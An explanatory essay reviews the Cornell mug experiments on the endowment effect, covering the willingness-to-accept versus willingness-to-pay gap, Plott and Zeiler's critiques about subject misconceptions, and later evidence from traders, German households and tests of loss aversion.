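# The Cornell Mug Experiment and the Endowment Effect as a Challenge to Stable Preferences

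## What the mug experiments did and found

The endowment effect is the hypothesis that owning a good raises its value to the owner. Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist, and the economists Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler reported the best-known evidence for it in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem* (1990). They gave coffee mugs to half the students in a class and let the other half offer to buy them. The owners asked about twice as much for a mug as their classmates would pay. This result challenges the assumption, ordinarily made by economists, that people have stable preferences, meaning that they rank outcomes the same way whatever they start with. Someone who prefers a mug to $4 when she owns the mug, but prefers the $4 when she doesn't, has no such stable ranking.

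### Two prices for one good

Economists can put a money value on a good in two ways. Willingness to pay (WTP) is the most a person without the good would give to get it, and willingness to accept (WTA) is the least an owner would take to give it up. If preferences are stable, the two should be nearly equal for a cheap good. A student who values a mug and $4 equally should pay up to $4 to get a mug and accept $4 or more to sell one, since she is weighing the same two things either way. The one exception in standard theory is a small income effect. An owner is richer than a non-owner by the value of the good, and richer people may put a higher price on things. But a $6 mug makes its owner only about $6 richer, which should hardly change how much she values a mug.

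Surveys had for years shown a gap between what people would pay and what they would demand. In a 1980 paper, Thaler asked people what they would pay for a cure if they had a one-in-a-thousand chance of having caught a fatal disease, and what they would demand to volunteer for research that carried the same risk. Typical answers were $200 and $10,000, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Richard H. Thaler* (2017), the scientific background to his Nobel prize. Thaler also named the endowment effect in the 1980 paper and attributed it to loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Kahneman and Amos Tversky had introduced that idea a year earlier to describe choices between gambles.

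The disease questions are weak evidence for it, though. In *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias* (1991), Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler judged a difference of that size much too large for ordinary loss aversion to explain. They thought the difference probably reflected the responsibility people feel when they choose to take on a risk.

The term "endowment effect" has also been used in two ways. In 1990 the three authors defined it as the extra value a good gains when it becomes someone's property. In 1991 they applied it to the pattern of prices, in which owners ask more than buyers offer. The distinction matters because this pattern, the WTA-WTP gap, is an observation that could have several causes, and the endowment effect as defined in 1990 is one of the proposed causes.

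Other economists had more mundane explanations for why people ask more to sell a good than they would pay to buy it. People learn to start high when they sell and low when they buy, and they may do so out of habit even when a questionnaire gives them no reason to. Market experience might break this habit. Don Coursey, John Hovis and William Schulze had found in 1987 that the gap between selling and buying prices narrowed over repeated auctions, although the median selling price at the end was still 2.6 times the median buying price. To test these explanations, Kahneman and colleagues needed a market with real money, repeated rounds and a clear prediction of how much trade to expect.

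### Why half the mugs should change hands

The prediction comes from the Coase theorem: if people can bargain and trade at no cost, goods end up with the same people no matter who owned them at the start, leaving aside income effects.

Suppose that Ann values a mug at $1, Ben at $3, Carla at $5 and Dev at $7, and that an experimenter gives one mug each to two of them at random. Whoever starts with the mugs, Carla and Dev should end up with them, because at a price of $4 Ann and Ben would sell and Carla and Dev would buy. There are six equally likely pairs of starting owners. Nobody trades if Carla and Dev start with the mugs, and both mugs are sold if Ann and Ben do. In each of the other four cases, one mug starts with someone who would keep it and the other with someone who would sell it, so there is one trade. The six cases produce six trades, an average of one trade for every two mugs.

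If owning a mug doubles its value, Ben would still pay only $3 for one but would not sell his for less than $6. The same six deals in a single-price market would then produce four trades instead of six. Kahneman and colleagues reported their results as the ratio V/V*, where V is the actual number of trades and V* is the number expected if ownership did not affect value. For the four people in this example, the ratio is 1 if their preferences are stable and 0.67 if ownership doubles their valuations.

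### Experiment 1

The first experiment took place in an advanced undergraduate class in law and economics at Cornell University. Each of the 44 students received 11 forms, one for each market. In the first three markets, students traded induced-value tokens, which are worth only the cash the experimenter will pay for them. Each student's form gave the token's value to that student, between $0.25 and $8.75, and assigned the student the role of owner or buyer. It also listed prices, and the student marked whether to trade at each one. The experimenters collected the forms, worked out the price at which supply met demand, and announced it along with the number of trades. They then picked three buyers and three sellers at random and paid them according to their choices. Students swapped roles from one token market to the next and got a new value each time.

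Theory predicted 11 trades in each of the three token markets. The students made 12, 11 and 10, an average of exactly 11, and the price matched the prediction every time.

The experimenters then put a Cornell mug, which sold for $6.00 at the campus bookstore, in front of every second student. They asked everyone to examine a mug, either their own or a neighbour's, and ran four markets with the same kind of form. The same students owned the mugs in all four. At the end, the experimenters would draw one market by lot and carry out only the trades agreed in it, so students had reason to take each one seriously. Buyers paid with their own money, and some borrowed from friends. The experimenters then gave boxed ballpoint pens, with price tags of $3.98, to the students who had been mug buyers, and ran four more markets.

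| Market | Trades (11 expected) | Market price | Median buying price | Median selling price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mugs, round 1 | 4 | $4.25 | $2.75 | $5.25 |
| Mugs, round 2 | 1 | $4.75 | $2.25 | $5.25 |
| Mugs, round 3 | 2 | $4.50 | $2.25 | $5.25 |
| Mugs, round 4 | 2 | $4.25 | $2.25 | $5.25 |
| Pens, round 1 | 4 | $1.25 | $0.75 | $2.50 |
| Pens, round 2 | 5 | $1.25 | $0.75 | $1.75 |
| Pens, round 3 | 4 | $1.25 | $0.75 | $2.25 |
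| Pens, round 4 | 5 | $1.25 | $0.75 | $1.75 |

Students made nine mug trades over four rounds, compared with the 44 that theory predicted, a ratio of 0.20. For pens the ratio was 0.41. Students heard the price and the number of trades after every round and could have adjusted, but the median mug owner wanted $5.25 in both the first round and the last. The median buyer's price fell from $2.75 to $2.25, which widened the gap between buyers and owners.

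The token markets provide much of the evidence against other explanations for the shortfall in mug trading. The same people had just used almost the same forms, under the same trading rules, and had traded tokens almost exactly as theory predicts. If confusing instructions, the nuisance of trading or a habit of bargaining had reduced mug trading, they should have reduced token trading too. Kahneman and colleagues also calculated that a commission of $0.25 a trade would have made no significant difference, so a small cost of trading would not explain the shortfall either.

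A token's value was printed on the student's form, but she had to decide for herself what a mug was worth. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler accepted that some ambiguity about value is necessary for a gap between buying and selling prices to appear, but denied that it is sufficient. A sceptic can reply that people fall back on bargaining habits precisely when they are unsure of a value, and the token markets cannot rule that out.

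### Repeating the result

Only the first two of the eight experiments took place at Cornell. In the second, 38 microeconomics students traded two or three mugs in each round, where theory predicted 9.5 trades, and they traded only slightly more cardboard binoculars. Experiments 3 and 4 took place at Simon Fraser University in Canada, where students wrote down a single limit price instead of ticking a list. Across all four experiments, the ratio of actual to expected trades was 0.91 for tokens and 0.31 for goods.

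Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler concluded that the gap did not shrink with practice. Experiment 4, the largest of the four with 74 students, supports that conclusion less well than the others. Over its five mug markets, the ratio of the median selling price to the median buying price fell from 3.8 to 2.8, then 2.2, then 1.8, where it stayed. Trades went from 6 in the first round to 4 and then up to 8, against about 18.5 expected. The gap was still large at the end, but the ratio had fallen by about half, and five rounds are too few to tell whether it had stopped falling.

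Readers of early drafts also suggested that owners might have exaggerated to push up the price, since the students' own answers set it in these markets. Experiment 5 removed this incentive with a random-price procedure that Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak had devised in 1964. People state their limits first, and the experimenter then draws the price at random. Their answers can't affect the price, so they do best to state their true limits. Suppose an owner would accept $4. If she claims to want $6 and the draw is $5, she keeps a mug that she would rather have sold. If she claims $3 and the draw is $3.50, she has to sell for less than the mug is worth to her.

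In six small tutorial groups at Simon Fraser University, 59 people used this procedure to trade tokens for imaginary money in two rounds, then mugs for real money. They made 13 of 14 expected token trades in the first round and 16 of 17 in the second. With mugs, their stated price limits implied 6 trades, compared with an expected 14.5. The median seller wanted $5.75 and the median buyer offered $2.25. Exaggeration to move the market price cannot explain this gap.

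Experiment 8 tested the Coase theorem more directly by letting people bargain face to face. In each of 35 pairs, the winner of a simple game got a large bar of Swiss chocolate. The loser got a ticket worth $3 to its holder and $5 to the winner, so both could gain if the loser sold it to the winner. Twenty-nine pairs agreed on a sale. All the pairs then bargained over the chocolate with no time limit, but only 7 bars were sold, compared with an expected 17.5. The ticket sales had left the potential buyers with an average of $3.14 more than the owners, which should have made a sale easier. Knetsch had found the same reluctance to trade in a separate experiment where everyone in a class received the same good, which suggests that the owners weren't reluctant just because they had won the chocolate in a game.

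### Sellers, buyers and choosers

The experiments so far establish a gap but don't show whether it comes from owners' reluctance to sell or buyers' reluctance to spend. Experiments 6 and 7 separated the two by adding a third group, the choosers, who had no mug and picked between a mug and cash at each price on a list. Choosers and sellers face the same material decision, since each goes home with either a mug or the money, and differ only in that sellers already have the mug. Comparing them therefore also rules out the income effect as an explanation.

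Loss aversion gives a definite prediction for all three groups. It assumes that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that they multiply any loss by a factor λ (lambda) greater than 1. In their 1991 column, Kahneman and colleagues put λ at about 2, based on studies of money and gambles. The derivation for sellers and buyers follows *Reference Dependent Preferences*, Dean's 2017 lecture notes from Columbia University. Let a mug be worth m dollars when a person counts it as a gain, and let an extra dollar always count as a dollar.

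- A chooser starts with neither the mug nor the cash, so both are gains. She is indifferent when the cash equals m, and her price is m.
- A seller starts with the mug. Giving it up costs her λm, and a payment of y dollars brings her y. She breaks even when y = λm.
- A buyer starts without the mug and gains m by getting it. If the z dollars she spends also feel like a loss, they cost her λz, and she breaks even when z = m/λ. If she does not feel ordinary spending as a loss, they cost her only z, and she will pay up to m.

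The selling price is λ² times the buying price under the first view of spending and λ times the buying price under the second, so a λ of 2 would produce a fourfold gap under the first view and a twofold gap under the second. Experiment 6 involved 77 students at Simon Fraser, and experiment 7 involved 117 at the University of British Columbia, where the experimenters left the price tags on the mugs. In the table below, λ is the ratio of the sellers' median to the choosers' median, and it is used to predict what buyers should pay under each version of the theory.

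| | Experiment 6 | Experiment 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosers' median price (m) | $3.12 | $3.50 |
| Sellers' median price (λm) | $7.12 | $7.00 |
| Implied λ | 2.28 | 2.00 |
| Predicted buying price if spending is not a loss (m) | $3.12 | $3.50 |
| Predicted buying price if spending is a loss (m/λ) | $1.37 | $1.75 |
| Buyers' actual median price | $2.87 | $2.00 |

Sellers in both experiments were very reluctant to give up the mug. They wanted at least twice as much as choosers did, even though both groups were offered the same mug and the same money. Because λ is calculated from the sellers' and choosers' prices, those prices fit the model automatically, and only the buyers' price can test it. The two experiments gave opposite results on that test. In experiment 6, the buyers' price was within 25 cents of the prediction that treats spending as no loss and $1.50 away from the prediction that treats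 it as a loss. In experiment 7, it was within 25 cents of the second prediction and $1.50 away from the first.

Kahneman and colleagues described the results of Experiments 6 and 7 as consistent and concluded that both showed "little reluctance to buy". Experiment 6 supports that conclusion, but Experiment 7 does not fit it well, since buyers valued the mug at $1.50 less than choosers did. With roughly 26 people per group in one experiment and 39 in the other, the medians are too imprecise to establish whether buyers were reluctant.

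Kahneman later co-wrote papers on both sides of the question of whether buyers feel money spent as a loss. Bateman, Kahneman and colleagues (2005), in *Testing competing models of loss aversion*, ran an experiment jointly designed to settle the disagreement, and their results broadly favoured the view that buyers do feel such a loss. Novemsky and Kahneman, in *The Boundaries of Loss Aversion*, proposed instead that people generally don't, because they part with the money as they intended to. How heavily buyers weigh spending is therefore less certain than owners' reluctance to sell.

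George Loewenstein and Kahneman tested whether owning a good makes it more attractive. They gave pens to half of a class of 63 and a token for an unspecified gift to the rest, then asked everyone to rank six possible gifts by attractiveness. Pen owners rated pens no higher than the others did. Yet when offered a choice between a pen and two chocolate bars, 56 percent of the owners chose the pen, compared with 24 percent of the rest. Kahneman and colleagues inferred that ownership mainly makes a good more painful to give up and does little to make it more appealing. If so, owners place extra value on a mug when they face losing it, as loss aversion would predict.

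### The authors' conclusion

Kahneman and colleagues expected the endowment effect where people own something for their own use and cannot easily replace it. They saw no reason for shopkeepers to be reluctant to sell their stock, or for anyone to hold on to a good when a perfect substitute was on sale nearby for less. One of their examples was Wimbledon tennis tickets, which the organisers allocate by lottery. On the standard account, if the resale market is efficient, lottery winners should be no more likely to attend than equally keen fans who have won the same value in cash. Kahneman and colleagues predicted that many winners would attend and turn down offers well above what they would have paid for a seat.

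Within those limits, Kahneman and colleagues argued that owners really did prefer the mug at prices where non-owners really did prefer the money. A seller who mistakenly overstates her price from habit should learn to stop through practice or competition. But the mug owners understood the procedure, had no incentive to misstate the lowest price they would accept, and kept asking for more after several rounds of feedback. In the 1990 paper, they described endowment effects and loss aversion as "fundamental characteristics of preferences", which neither experience nor market discipline was likely to remove. A year later, Kahneman and colleagues concluded that economists must give up the idea of a stable order of preference in favour of one that depends on the reference point.

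## Whether the experimental procedure produces the gap

Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler took the smooth trade in tokens as evidence that their mug owners understood the task. The economist Charles Plott and the legal scholar Kathryn Zeiler suspected that misunderstanding still contributed to the gap between buying and selling prices. In their 2005 paper *The willingness to pay-willingness to accept gap, the "endowment effect," subject misconceptions*, they reported that the gap disappeared once they took enough care to prevent misunderstanding. If they are right, the gap is poor evidence about what people prefer.

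### Turning the gap on and off

The random-price procedure rewards honest answers, but it is unlike ordinary trade, and people who don't understand it may bargain out of habit. Sellers would then ask for more than buyers offered, even if both valued the mug equally.

Plott and Zeiler listed 39 sets of earlier results, some with a gap and some without, and found that researchers did not agree on what counts as a misconception or how to prevent one. Plott and Zeiler had no theory of confusion to work from, so they treated each safeguard in the literature as a clue to what its designer feared, and applied all the safeguards together.

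They began by repeating the random-price version of the 1990 experiment, with its two practice rounds of token trading, and the gap appeared.

The new procedure involved much more teaching. The experimenter explained how people could find the most they would pay for an item (would I pay $1, $5, $6?) and worked through examples of how bidding above or below that amount could backfire. The experimenter also showed a tally of 200 digits from the random number table to persuade people that nobody was rigging the prices. Answers were anonymous.

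People also practised for money in 14 rounds of pricing lotteries, sometimes as sellers and sometimes as buyers. Four of the lotteries paid a small fixed sum, so each had a correct price. Two more had small stakes, and eight had top prizes of $5 to $11. Plott and Zeiler ran three versions of the experiment, with 74 people in all, and observed no gap in mug prices. In one version the mug round came before the lotteries, so the paid practice was not essential to the result.

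Plott and Zeiler concluded that experimenters could turn the gap on and off for the same good, and that the gap therefore did not reflect "a fundamental feature of human preferences". Their experiments establish that procedure matters, but it is harder to tell whether the new procedure worked by removing confusion. Plott and Zeiler applied all the safeguards at once, so their results don't show which one closed the gap. They also changed the 1990 procedure in ways that had little to do with understanding, by paying people a fee for turning up and giving mugs to buyers as well as sellers.

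### The gap in the lottery rounds

Plott and Zeiler's 2005 paper did not analyze the lottery rounds in detail. In a footnote, they described the data from those rounds as contaminated because they had designed the rounds only for training. All the selling rounds came before the buying rounds, and the experimenters corrected mistakes and answered questions aloud throughout. Plott and Zeiler sent a supplement to anyone who asked for the data, and in it they disclosed that lottery sellers had asked for more than lottery buyers offered.

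In *The Willingness to Pay—Willingness to Accept Gap, the "Endowment Effect," Subject Misconceptions*, a comment on the 2005 paper, Isoni, Loomes and Sugden (2011) re-ran the experiment with 100 people. They used computerised instructions to avoid the contamination described in the footnote. Like Plott and Zeiler, they found no gap for mugs, but they found a persistent gap for lotteries.

Confusion about the procedure does not easily explain why the gap disappeared for mugs but remained for lotteries. People priced both under the same rules, after being trained in the same procedure. If misunderstanding those rules caused the gap between sellers' and buyers' prices, training that removed it for mugs should have removed it for lotteries too.

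Isoni and colleagues suggested two other reasons why the mug gap might vanish. The first was that the show-up fee would raise buyers' offers, because people often spend money they have just received more freely than their own (the house money effect). The second was that sellers may see a sale as a loss only when the experimenter stresses the roles of buyer and seller or places the mug in a certain way. On that view, the 2005 procedure removed the sense of loss without changing people's preferences.

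Plott and Zeiler (2010), in *Endowment Effect Theory, Subject Misconceptions and Enhancement Effect Theory*, answered that they had never claimed to remove every gap. They were challenging a specific theory, in which the value people place on a good changes abruptly at the amount they own. Its supporters had tested it with mugs and similar goods, and its main formal statement covered only choices without risk. The lotteries were meant to teach participants the pricing rules, and participants had no training for the lotteries themselves.

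That defence is only partly convincing. In the 2005 abstract, Plott and Zeiler mentioned both lotteries and mugs and then reported no gap, and they agreed in their reply that the abstract should have described the lotteries as training tools. The paper's conclusion was also broader than their reply suggests. In the passage reproduced in the forum post *[Link] Is the Endowment Effect Real?*, they attributed the conflicting results in the literature to differences in controls rather than between goods, among which they named lotteries. A lottery gap that survives the controls counts against that broader claim, though not against the narrower one about mugs.

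Plott and Zeiler had a better reply about the show-up fee. A direct test would repeat the 1990 procedure, obtain the gap, and then see whether adding a fee removes it. Isoni and colleagues had not run the 1990 procedure, so they had nothing to compare with.

### Were the lottery buyers and sellers confused?

Plott and Zeiler also looked for signs of confusion in both sets of lottery data. The clearest signs come from the four "lotteries" that paid a fixed sum. If a ticket is certain to pay 20 pence, a person who understands the procedure will price it at 20 pence, give or take the 5-pence step between permitted answers. On average, 23 percent of Isoni and colleagues' subjects mispriced the ticket in each round, compared with 3.4 percent in the original experiment.

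Plott and Zeiler read this as proof that the new instructions had left people confused. It is also a problem for their own theory, because if confusion produces the gap, this more confused group was the most likely to show one, yet it showed no gap for mugs either. But participants may have learned the rules by the time they priced a mug. For lotteries with uncertain payoffs, only 3.6 percent of answers were irrational, meaning above the highest possible payoff or below the lowest. Plott and Zeiler found such a sudden improvement suspicious, but this test is also much easier to pass. For a lottery that pays either £1.50 or £3.50, 41 different answers would pass.

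They then counted answers at or beyond the limits of what a lottery could pay. For example, someone who offers only £1.50 for an even chance of £1.50 or £3.50 is behaving as if the lower payoff were certain. Of Isoni and colleagues' 100 subjects, 15 offered £1.50 or less when buying this lottery. The table gives the shares of such answers for the larger lotteries in both experiments, except two of Plott and Zeiler's in which people could lose money.

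| Share of stated prices | Isoni and colleagues, selling | Isoni and colleagues, buying | Plott and Zeiler, selling | Plott and Zeiler, buying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At or above the highest payoff | 7.3% | 3.8% | 7.7% | 3.2% |
| At or below the lowest payoff | 1.8% | 14.0% | 0.9% | 5.0% |

Sellers leaned towards the top payoff and buyers towards the bottom one. Plott and Zeiler conjectured that being asked for a selling price leads people to expect the lottery to pay well, while being asked for a buying price leads them to expect it to pay badly. If so, sellers and buyers are not valuing the same thing, and the difference between their prices doesn't show how ownership affects value.

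They offered this idea tentatively, and the figures give it only limited support. In Isoni and colleagues' data, about 91 percent of selling prices and 82 percent of buying prices lay strictly between the two payoffs. The extreme answers can widen the average gap, but the false belief behind them could explain the whole gap only if many other people held it in a milder form.

Loss aversion could also make lottery sellers ask more than buyers offer, even if neither misjudges the odds. In a theory that Sugden proposed in 2003, an owner compares the sale price with what her lottery would have paid. If she sells the lottery above at price p, she has an even chance of losing 3.50 − p and of gaining p − 1.50. If losses count double, she breaks even when 2(3.50 − p) = p − 1.50, which gives a price of £2.83. A buyer gains 3.50 − p if the lottery pays well and loses p − 1.50 if it pays badly, so he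 breaks even when 3.50 − p = 2(p − 1.50), which gives £2.17. Their prices differ by 66 pence even though both understand the lottery. But on this theory, no finite degree of loss aversion would raise the seller's price to £3.50 or lower the buyer's to £1.50. Plott and Zeiler therefore have good reason to treat the extreme answers as a problem, but less reason to use them to dismiss the rest.

### A mug gap despite the controls

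Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015), in *The willingness to pay-willingness to accept gap*, followed the same design. Like both earlier teams, they found a gap for lotteries. They also found one for mugs, which the earlier teams had not, despite the training and paid practice. A similar experiment with USB sticks also produced a gap.

To separate people who understood the task from people who didn't, they used the practice rounds and two extra lottery tasks to identify those who never made a dominated choice, meaning one that another available option is sure to match and may beat. This group still asked more for a mug than they would pay for one. Some of them may have misunderstood something that the lottery tasks could not reveal, but they had shown repeatedly that they could use the pricing procedure to their advantage. Their results are the best evidence in this dispute that the gap can occur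 without confusion about the pricing rules.

Two teams have found no mug gap under these controls, and one has found a clear gap. The controls evidently do not remove the gap reliably, and the three teams' results do not settle when they do.

Everyone in the dispute accepts that the 1990 procedure produces a gap, and more recent replications support this. In April 2025, Kurt, Livingston and Young (2025) registered a plan to repeat it in separate classes of about 20 to 34 students at Bentley University in Massachusetts. Sellers keep a $12.98 university mug with them for about 20 minutes before the experiment begins. Everyone then takes part in two hypothetical rounds with tokens and one real round with mugs, at prices from $0 to $12.50. By then, the team had already run the experiment six times and planned five more.

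An interim estimate from five of those classes put the gap at about 0.61 standard deviations. If prices followed a bell curve, a random seller's asking price would exceed a random buyer's offer about two-thirds of the time. Kurt and colleagues deliberately made each class too small to be convincing alone, because they mainly want to study how to combine weak replications. The study cannot settle the argument about confusion, because it repeats the procedure that Plott and Zeiler criticised and does not compare it with theirs.

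### Swaps without prices

In an experiment published in 1989, Knetsch studied the effect of ownership without asking anyone to name a price. Some students received a mug and others received chocolate, and both groups could swap for the other item. A third group chose between the two, and 56 percent took the mug. If it made no difference what people started with, about the same share of each group should have ended up with a mug. Instead, 89 percent of the mug owners kept their mugs, and only 10 percent of the chocolate owners swapped for one.

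This tendency to keep whichever good one starts with is called an exchange asymmetry. Confusion about random prices cannot explain it, because exchange experiments have no prices. They also create almost no income effect and give participants no reason to bluff.

Plott and Zeiler (2007), in *Exchange Asymmetries Incorrectly Interpreted as Evidence of Endowment Effect Theory*, proposed that people with ordinary preferences might keep what they receive because of how the experimenter hands it over. A student who hears that the mug is hers may take this as a hint that it is the better item, or think it rude to give it back. She may also think it is the better item if she doesn't know that the items were assigned at random. If the mug is already in front of her, keeping it is less trouble than swapping. If the students can see one another's choices, she may follow the others.

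In experiments with mugs and pens, Plott and Zeiler varied the wording, the placement of the goods, the random assignment and the privacy of the decision. The table compares Knetsch's results with those from a draft of Plott and Zeiler's paper.

| Share who went home with a mug | Started with a mug | Started with the other good |
|---|---|---|
| Knetsch, mugs and chocolate | 89% | 10% |
| Plott and Zeiler, baseline, mugs and pens | 84% | 28% |
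| Plott and Zeiler, full controls, mugs and pens | 54% | 67% |

In the baseline, mug owners were 56 percentage points more likely than pen owners to end up with a mug. Under full controls, they were 13 points less likely, so the usual asymmetry disappeared. Simple loss aversion, in which people are reluctant to part with anything they own, does not predict this, because participants under full controls owned their mugs and pens as much as those in the baseline did. They were free to take the items home, yet many swapped.

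### Did the controls remove confusion or ownership?

Defenders of the endowment effect can reply that their theory depends on whether a person has come to regard the mug as hers, so that parting with it feels like a loss, and not on whether she legally owns it. Some of the controls could weaken that sense of ownership. Not telling people that the mug is theirs, and keeping it off their desks, may remove a hint about its quality, but may also prevent them from becoming attached to it. This objection is weaker against random assignment and privacy, which should leave the sense of ownership largely intact. Comparing the baseline with the full controls cannot separate the two accounts, because all four features changed together.

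The pricing experiments have the same problem in reverse, because Plott and Zeiler may have given buyers some of the attachment that sellers usually have. In the 1990 classroom, buyers could examine a neighbour's mug, but in 2005 the experimenters handed them one. If holding a mug for a while makes people feel that it is partly theirs, buyers and sellers would name similar prices for a reason unrelated to better understanding.

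*What Makes Buyers Willing to Pay More?* (Raeva-Beri and Jansson-Boyd, 2025) reviews several experiments on this question. In 2007, Jochen Reb and Terry Connolly handed mugs to half of their sellers and half of their buyers, which let them vary possession separately from ownership. People with a mug in their possession valued it more highly and felt more strongly that it was theirs, whether or not they owned it. In 2011, Winston Koh and Wei-Kang Wong kept the 2005 safeguards they considered necessary to prevent confusion but did not give buyers a mug to hold, and the gap returned. They also framed the sale as a loss and removed any suggested values from the training, so possession may not have been the only cause. Even so, their result is hard to reconcile with the view that removing confusion is enough to close the gap.

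Plott and Zeiler moved partway towards this position in their 2010 reply. They suggested that acquiring and owning a good can give it new features that people value, which they called an enhancement effect. An owner might then ask more for her mug without giving extra weight to losses. This explanation competes with loss aversion but fits the endowment effect as Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler defined it in 1990, since ownership would still raise the good's value. By then both sides allowed that ownership might affect value, and part of their disagreement was about how.

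Raeva-Beri and Jansson-Boyd tried to isolate physical contact, one part of possession. They recruited 67 undergraduates, all as buyers, and dropped 12 whose answers were inconsistent. Each of the remaining 55 priced a pen in three conditions: seeing it without touching it, seeing and touching it, and feeling it inside a box without seeing it. Some had a pen with a soft rubber grip, and others had the same pen with the grip replaced by a strip of Velcro that was unpleasant to hold.

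| Average price offered | Look only | Look and touch | Touch only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pen with soft grip | £0.82 | £1.15 | £1.02 |
| Pen with Velcro grip | £0.42 | £0.38 | £0.38 |

Touching the soft pen raised buyers' offers by 40 percent, although they did not own it. Touching the Velcro pen made no significant difference. Raeva-Beri and Jansson-Boyd concluded that touch is a "foundational antecedent" of the endowment effect and may act as a kind of psychological ownership. Their data fit at least as well with the simpler explanation that people who handle a pen learn how comfortable it is. The increase was clearest among people who rely on touch to judge products, as one would expect if touch provides information. A sense of ownership should have made the Velcro pen more valuable too, unless dislike cancelled it out. But more than half of the Velcro group would not take the pen even for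 free, so an increase would have been hard to detect. The researchers included no sellers and did not ask participants whether the pen felt like theirs.

The result partly supports the objection about the 2005 mugs, because it shows that handling a good can raise what buyers will pay, whatever the reason. But the rise was only 40 percent, and the 1990 buyers' prices would have had to double to match the sellers'. If handling affects mugs as much as it affects pens, touch alone would have narrowed Plott and Zeiler's gap but not closed it.

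## Evidence from traders, national samples and tests of loss aversion

The mug experiments used students and goods worth a few dollars. Later researchers tested other people and other goods, and checked whether the people who dislike losses most are also the most reluctant to sell.

### The gap for other goods

Horowitz and McConnell (1999), in *A Review of WTA/WTP Studies*, collected 45 studies of goods ranging from chocolate and hunting licences to nuclear waste sites and contaminated sandwiches. For each experiment, they divided the average selling price by the average buying price. The ratio averaged about 7 across 201 experiments, but the median was 2.6 because some very large ratios pulled up the average.

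| Type of good | Average ratio of selling to buying price | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Public or non-market goods | 10.4 | 46 |
| Health and safety | 10.1 | 32 |
| Ordinary private goods | 2.9 | 59 |
| Lotteries | 2.1 | 25 |
| Getting or giving up something sooner or later | 2.0 | 39 |

The ratio is larger for goods that are less like the things people ordinarily buy. Stable preferences could explain part of this pattern. A person's income limits what she can pay for clean air but not what she can demand for giving it up, and she may demand a great deal if she can't buy a substitute. The ratio of 2.9 for ordinary goods is harder to explain with standard theory, because mugs and chocolate are cheap and easy to replace.

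Horowitz and McConnell also checked whether weak methods inflated the ratios. Experiments with real money did not have significantly lower ratios than hypothetical ones, and procedures that rewarded honest answers had higher ratios. Students had lower ratios than the general public, except for ordinary goods, where the ratios were similar. Hypothetical questions and student samples therefore don't seem to explain the gap. But the review predates Plott and Zeiler's combined safeguards, so it cannot settle whether confusion causes the gap.

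### Experienced traders

In 2003, the economist John List reported evidence that experience can remove the endowment effect, which Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler had thought unlikely. He ran Knetsch's swapping experiment in markets for sports cards and other collectibles, giving people one piece of memorabilia and offering to exchange it for another. Inexperienced collectors mostly kept what they had, but dealers and frequent traders swapped nearly half the time, which is close to what standard theory predicts.

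People who trade often may be those who never minded parting with things. List ran another experiment to check this and concluded that experience itself reduced the reluctance to trade.

In a 2010 study of what traders learn from experience, Dirk Engelmann and Guillaume Hollard ran practice rounds in which some participants had to trade and others could keep what they had. Afterward, the usual exchange asymmetry appeared only among those who had been free not to trade. Engelmann and Hollard argued that inexperienced people see trading itself as risky, and that people who avoid it never learn otherwise. On this account, an owner may turn down a swap even if she values her good no more than a non-owner does. This could also explain why optional practice often fails to help. Horowitz and McConnell found only mixed evidence that repeating an experiment with the same people shrinks the gap.

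### Towels and notebooks in German households

Fehr and Kübler (2022), in *The Endowment Effect in the General Population*, ran a swapping experiment within the Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running representative survey of German households. Interviewers usually bring a small gift. In the 2018 wave, they gave about 2,800 respondents either a microfibre towel or a notebook with a pen, each worth about €5, and offered to swap it for the other at the end of the interview.

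Software assigned the gifts at random, so about half of the respondents should have wanted to swap, even if one gift was more popular. For example, if 60 percent of people prefer the notebook, 60 percent of towel owners and 40 percent of notebook owners should swap. But only 38 percent of towel owners and 28 percent of notebook owners swapped, for an overall rate of 32 percent.

Fehr and Kübler drew on Plott and Zeiler's recommended procedures, and the interviewers showed respondents both items before handing one over. But respondents had their gift with them when they chose, and they made their choice in front of the interviewer. Plott and Zeiler had suspected that both conditions discourage swaps. The experiment therefore shows that the asymmetry is common among the general public, but it does not rule out all of Plott and Zeiler's explanations for it.

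To measure loss aversion, Fehr and Kübler asked respondents whether they would accept a series of imaginary coin tosses, each offering a gain of €45 against a loss of between €5 and €55. They also asked how large a gain would make up for an even chance of losing €25 or €100. If loss aversion makes people keep their gifts, those who demanded the largest gains relative to the losses should have swapped least, but Fehr and Kübler found no such relationship.

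This result is not decisive, because people may weigh the loss of a towel differently from the loss of money. But the swaps seem to reflect lasting differences between respondents. Those who swapped were more likely to own shares and to move home within Germany over the following year. Respondents also swapped more often just before payday than just after. Fehr and Kübler cite similar evidence from small-scale farmers in Zambia, who traded more when money was short.

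### One person's two prices

In most pricing experiments, some people sell and others buy, so researchers can't compare the same person's selling and buying prices. Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023), in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*, asked 4,000 American adults, in representative samples, for both prices. The adults priced lottery tickets, such as one with an even chance of paying about $10 or nothing, and the researchers paid them according to some of their choices. On average, people would sell a ticket for 90 percent of its expected value but pay only 68 percent to buy one. For the $10 ticket, these prices would be about $4.50 and $3.40.

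Individual participants varied widely around the averages. Fifty-eight percent asked more than they would pay, 12 percent named equal prices, and 30 percent would pay more than they asked. Price lists measure values only roughly, and a different way of coding the answers shrinks the last group to as little as 15 percent. Carelessness is unlikely to explain the whole group, since participants who showed this pattern for one ticket had a 65 percent chance of showing it for the other.

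People's selling prices also barely predicted their buying prices, with a correlation of about −0.1, where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect match. Random error does not explain the weak correlation, because people who asked a high price for one ticket tended to ask a high price for the other, and buying prices were similarly consistent across the two tickets.

Loss aversion does not easily explain a near-zero correlation between what people would pay for a lottery ticket and what they would ask to sell one. If Ann likes lottery tickets more than Ben does, she should both pay more and ask more, which raises the correlation. If she is more loss averse than he is, she should pay less and ask the same or more, which lowers it. The correlation would be close to zero only if the two effects happened to cancel out.

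Chapman and colleagues also tested the link with loss aversion directly, using three measures based on choices between gambles. In the full sample, none was positively related to the gap, and one was negatively related. This is stronger evidence than the German result because both the tickets and the gambles paid out in money, so the lack of a positive relationship cannot be due to people feeling differently about losing towels and losing cash.

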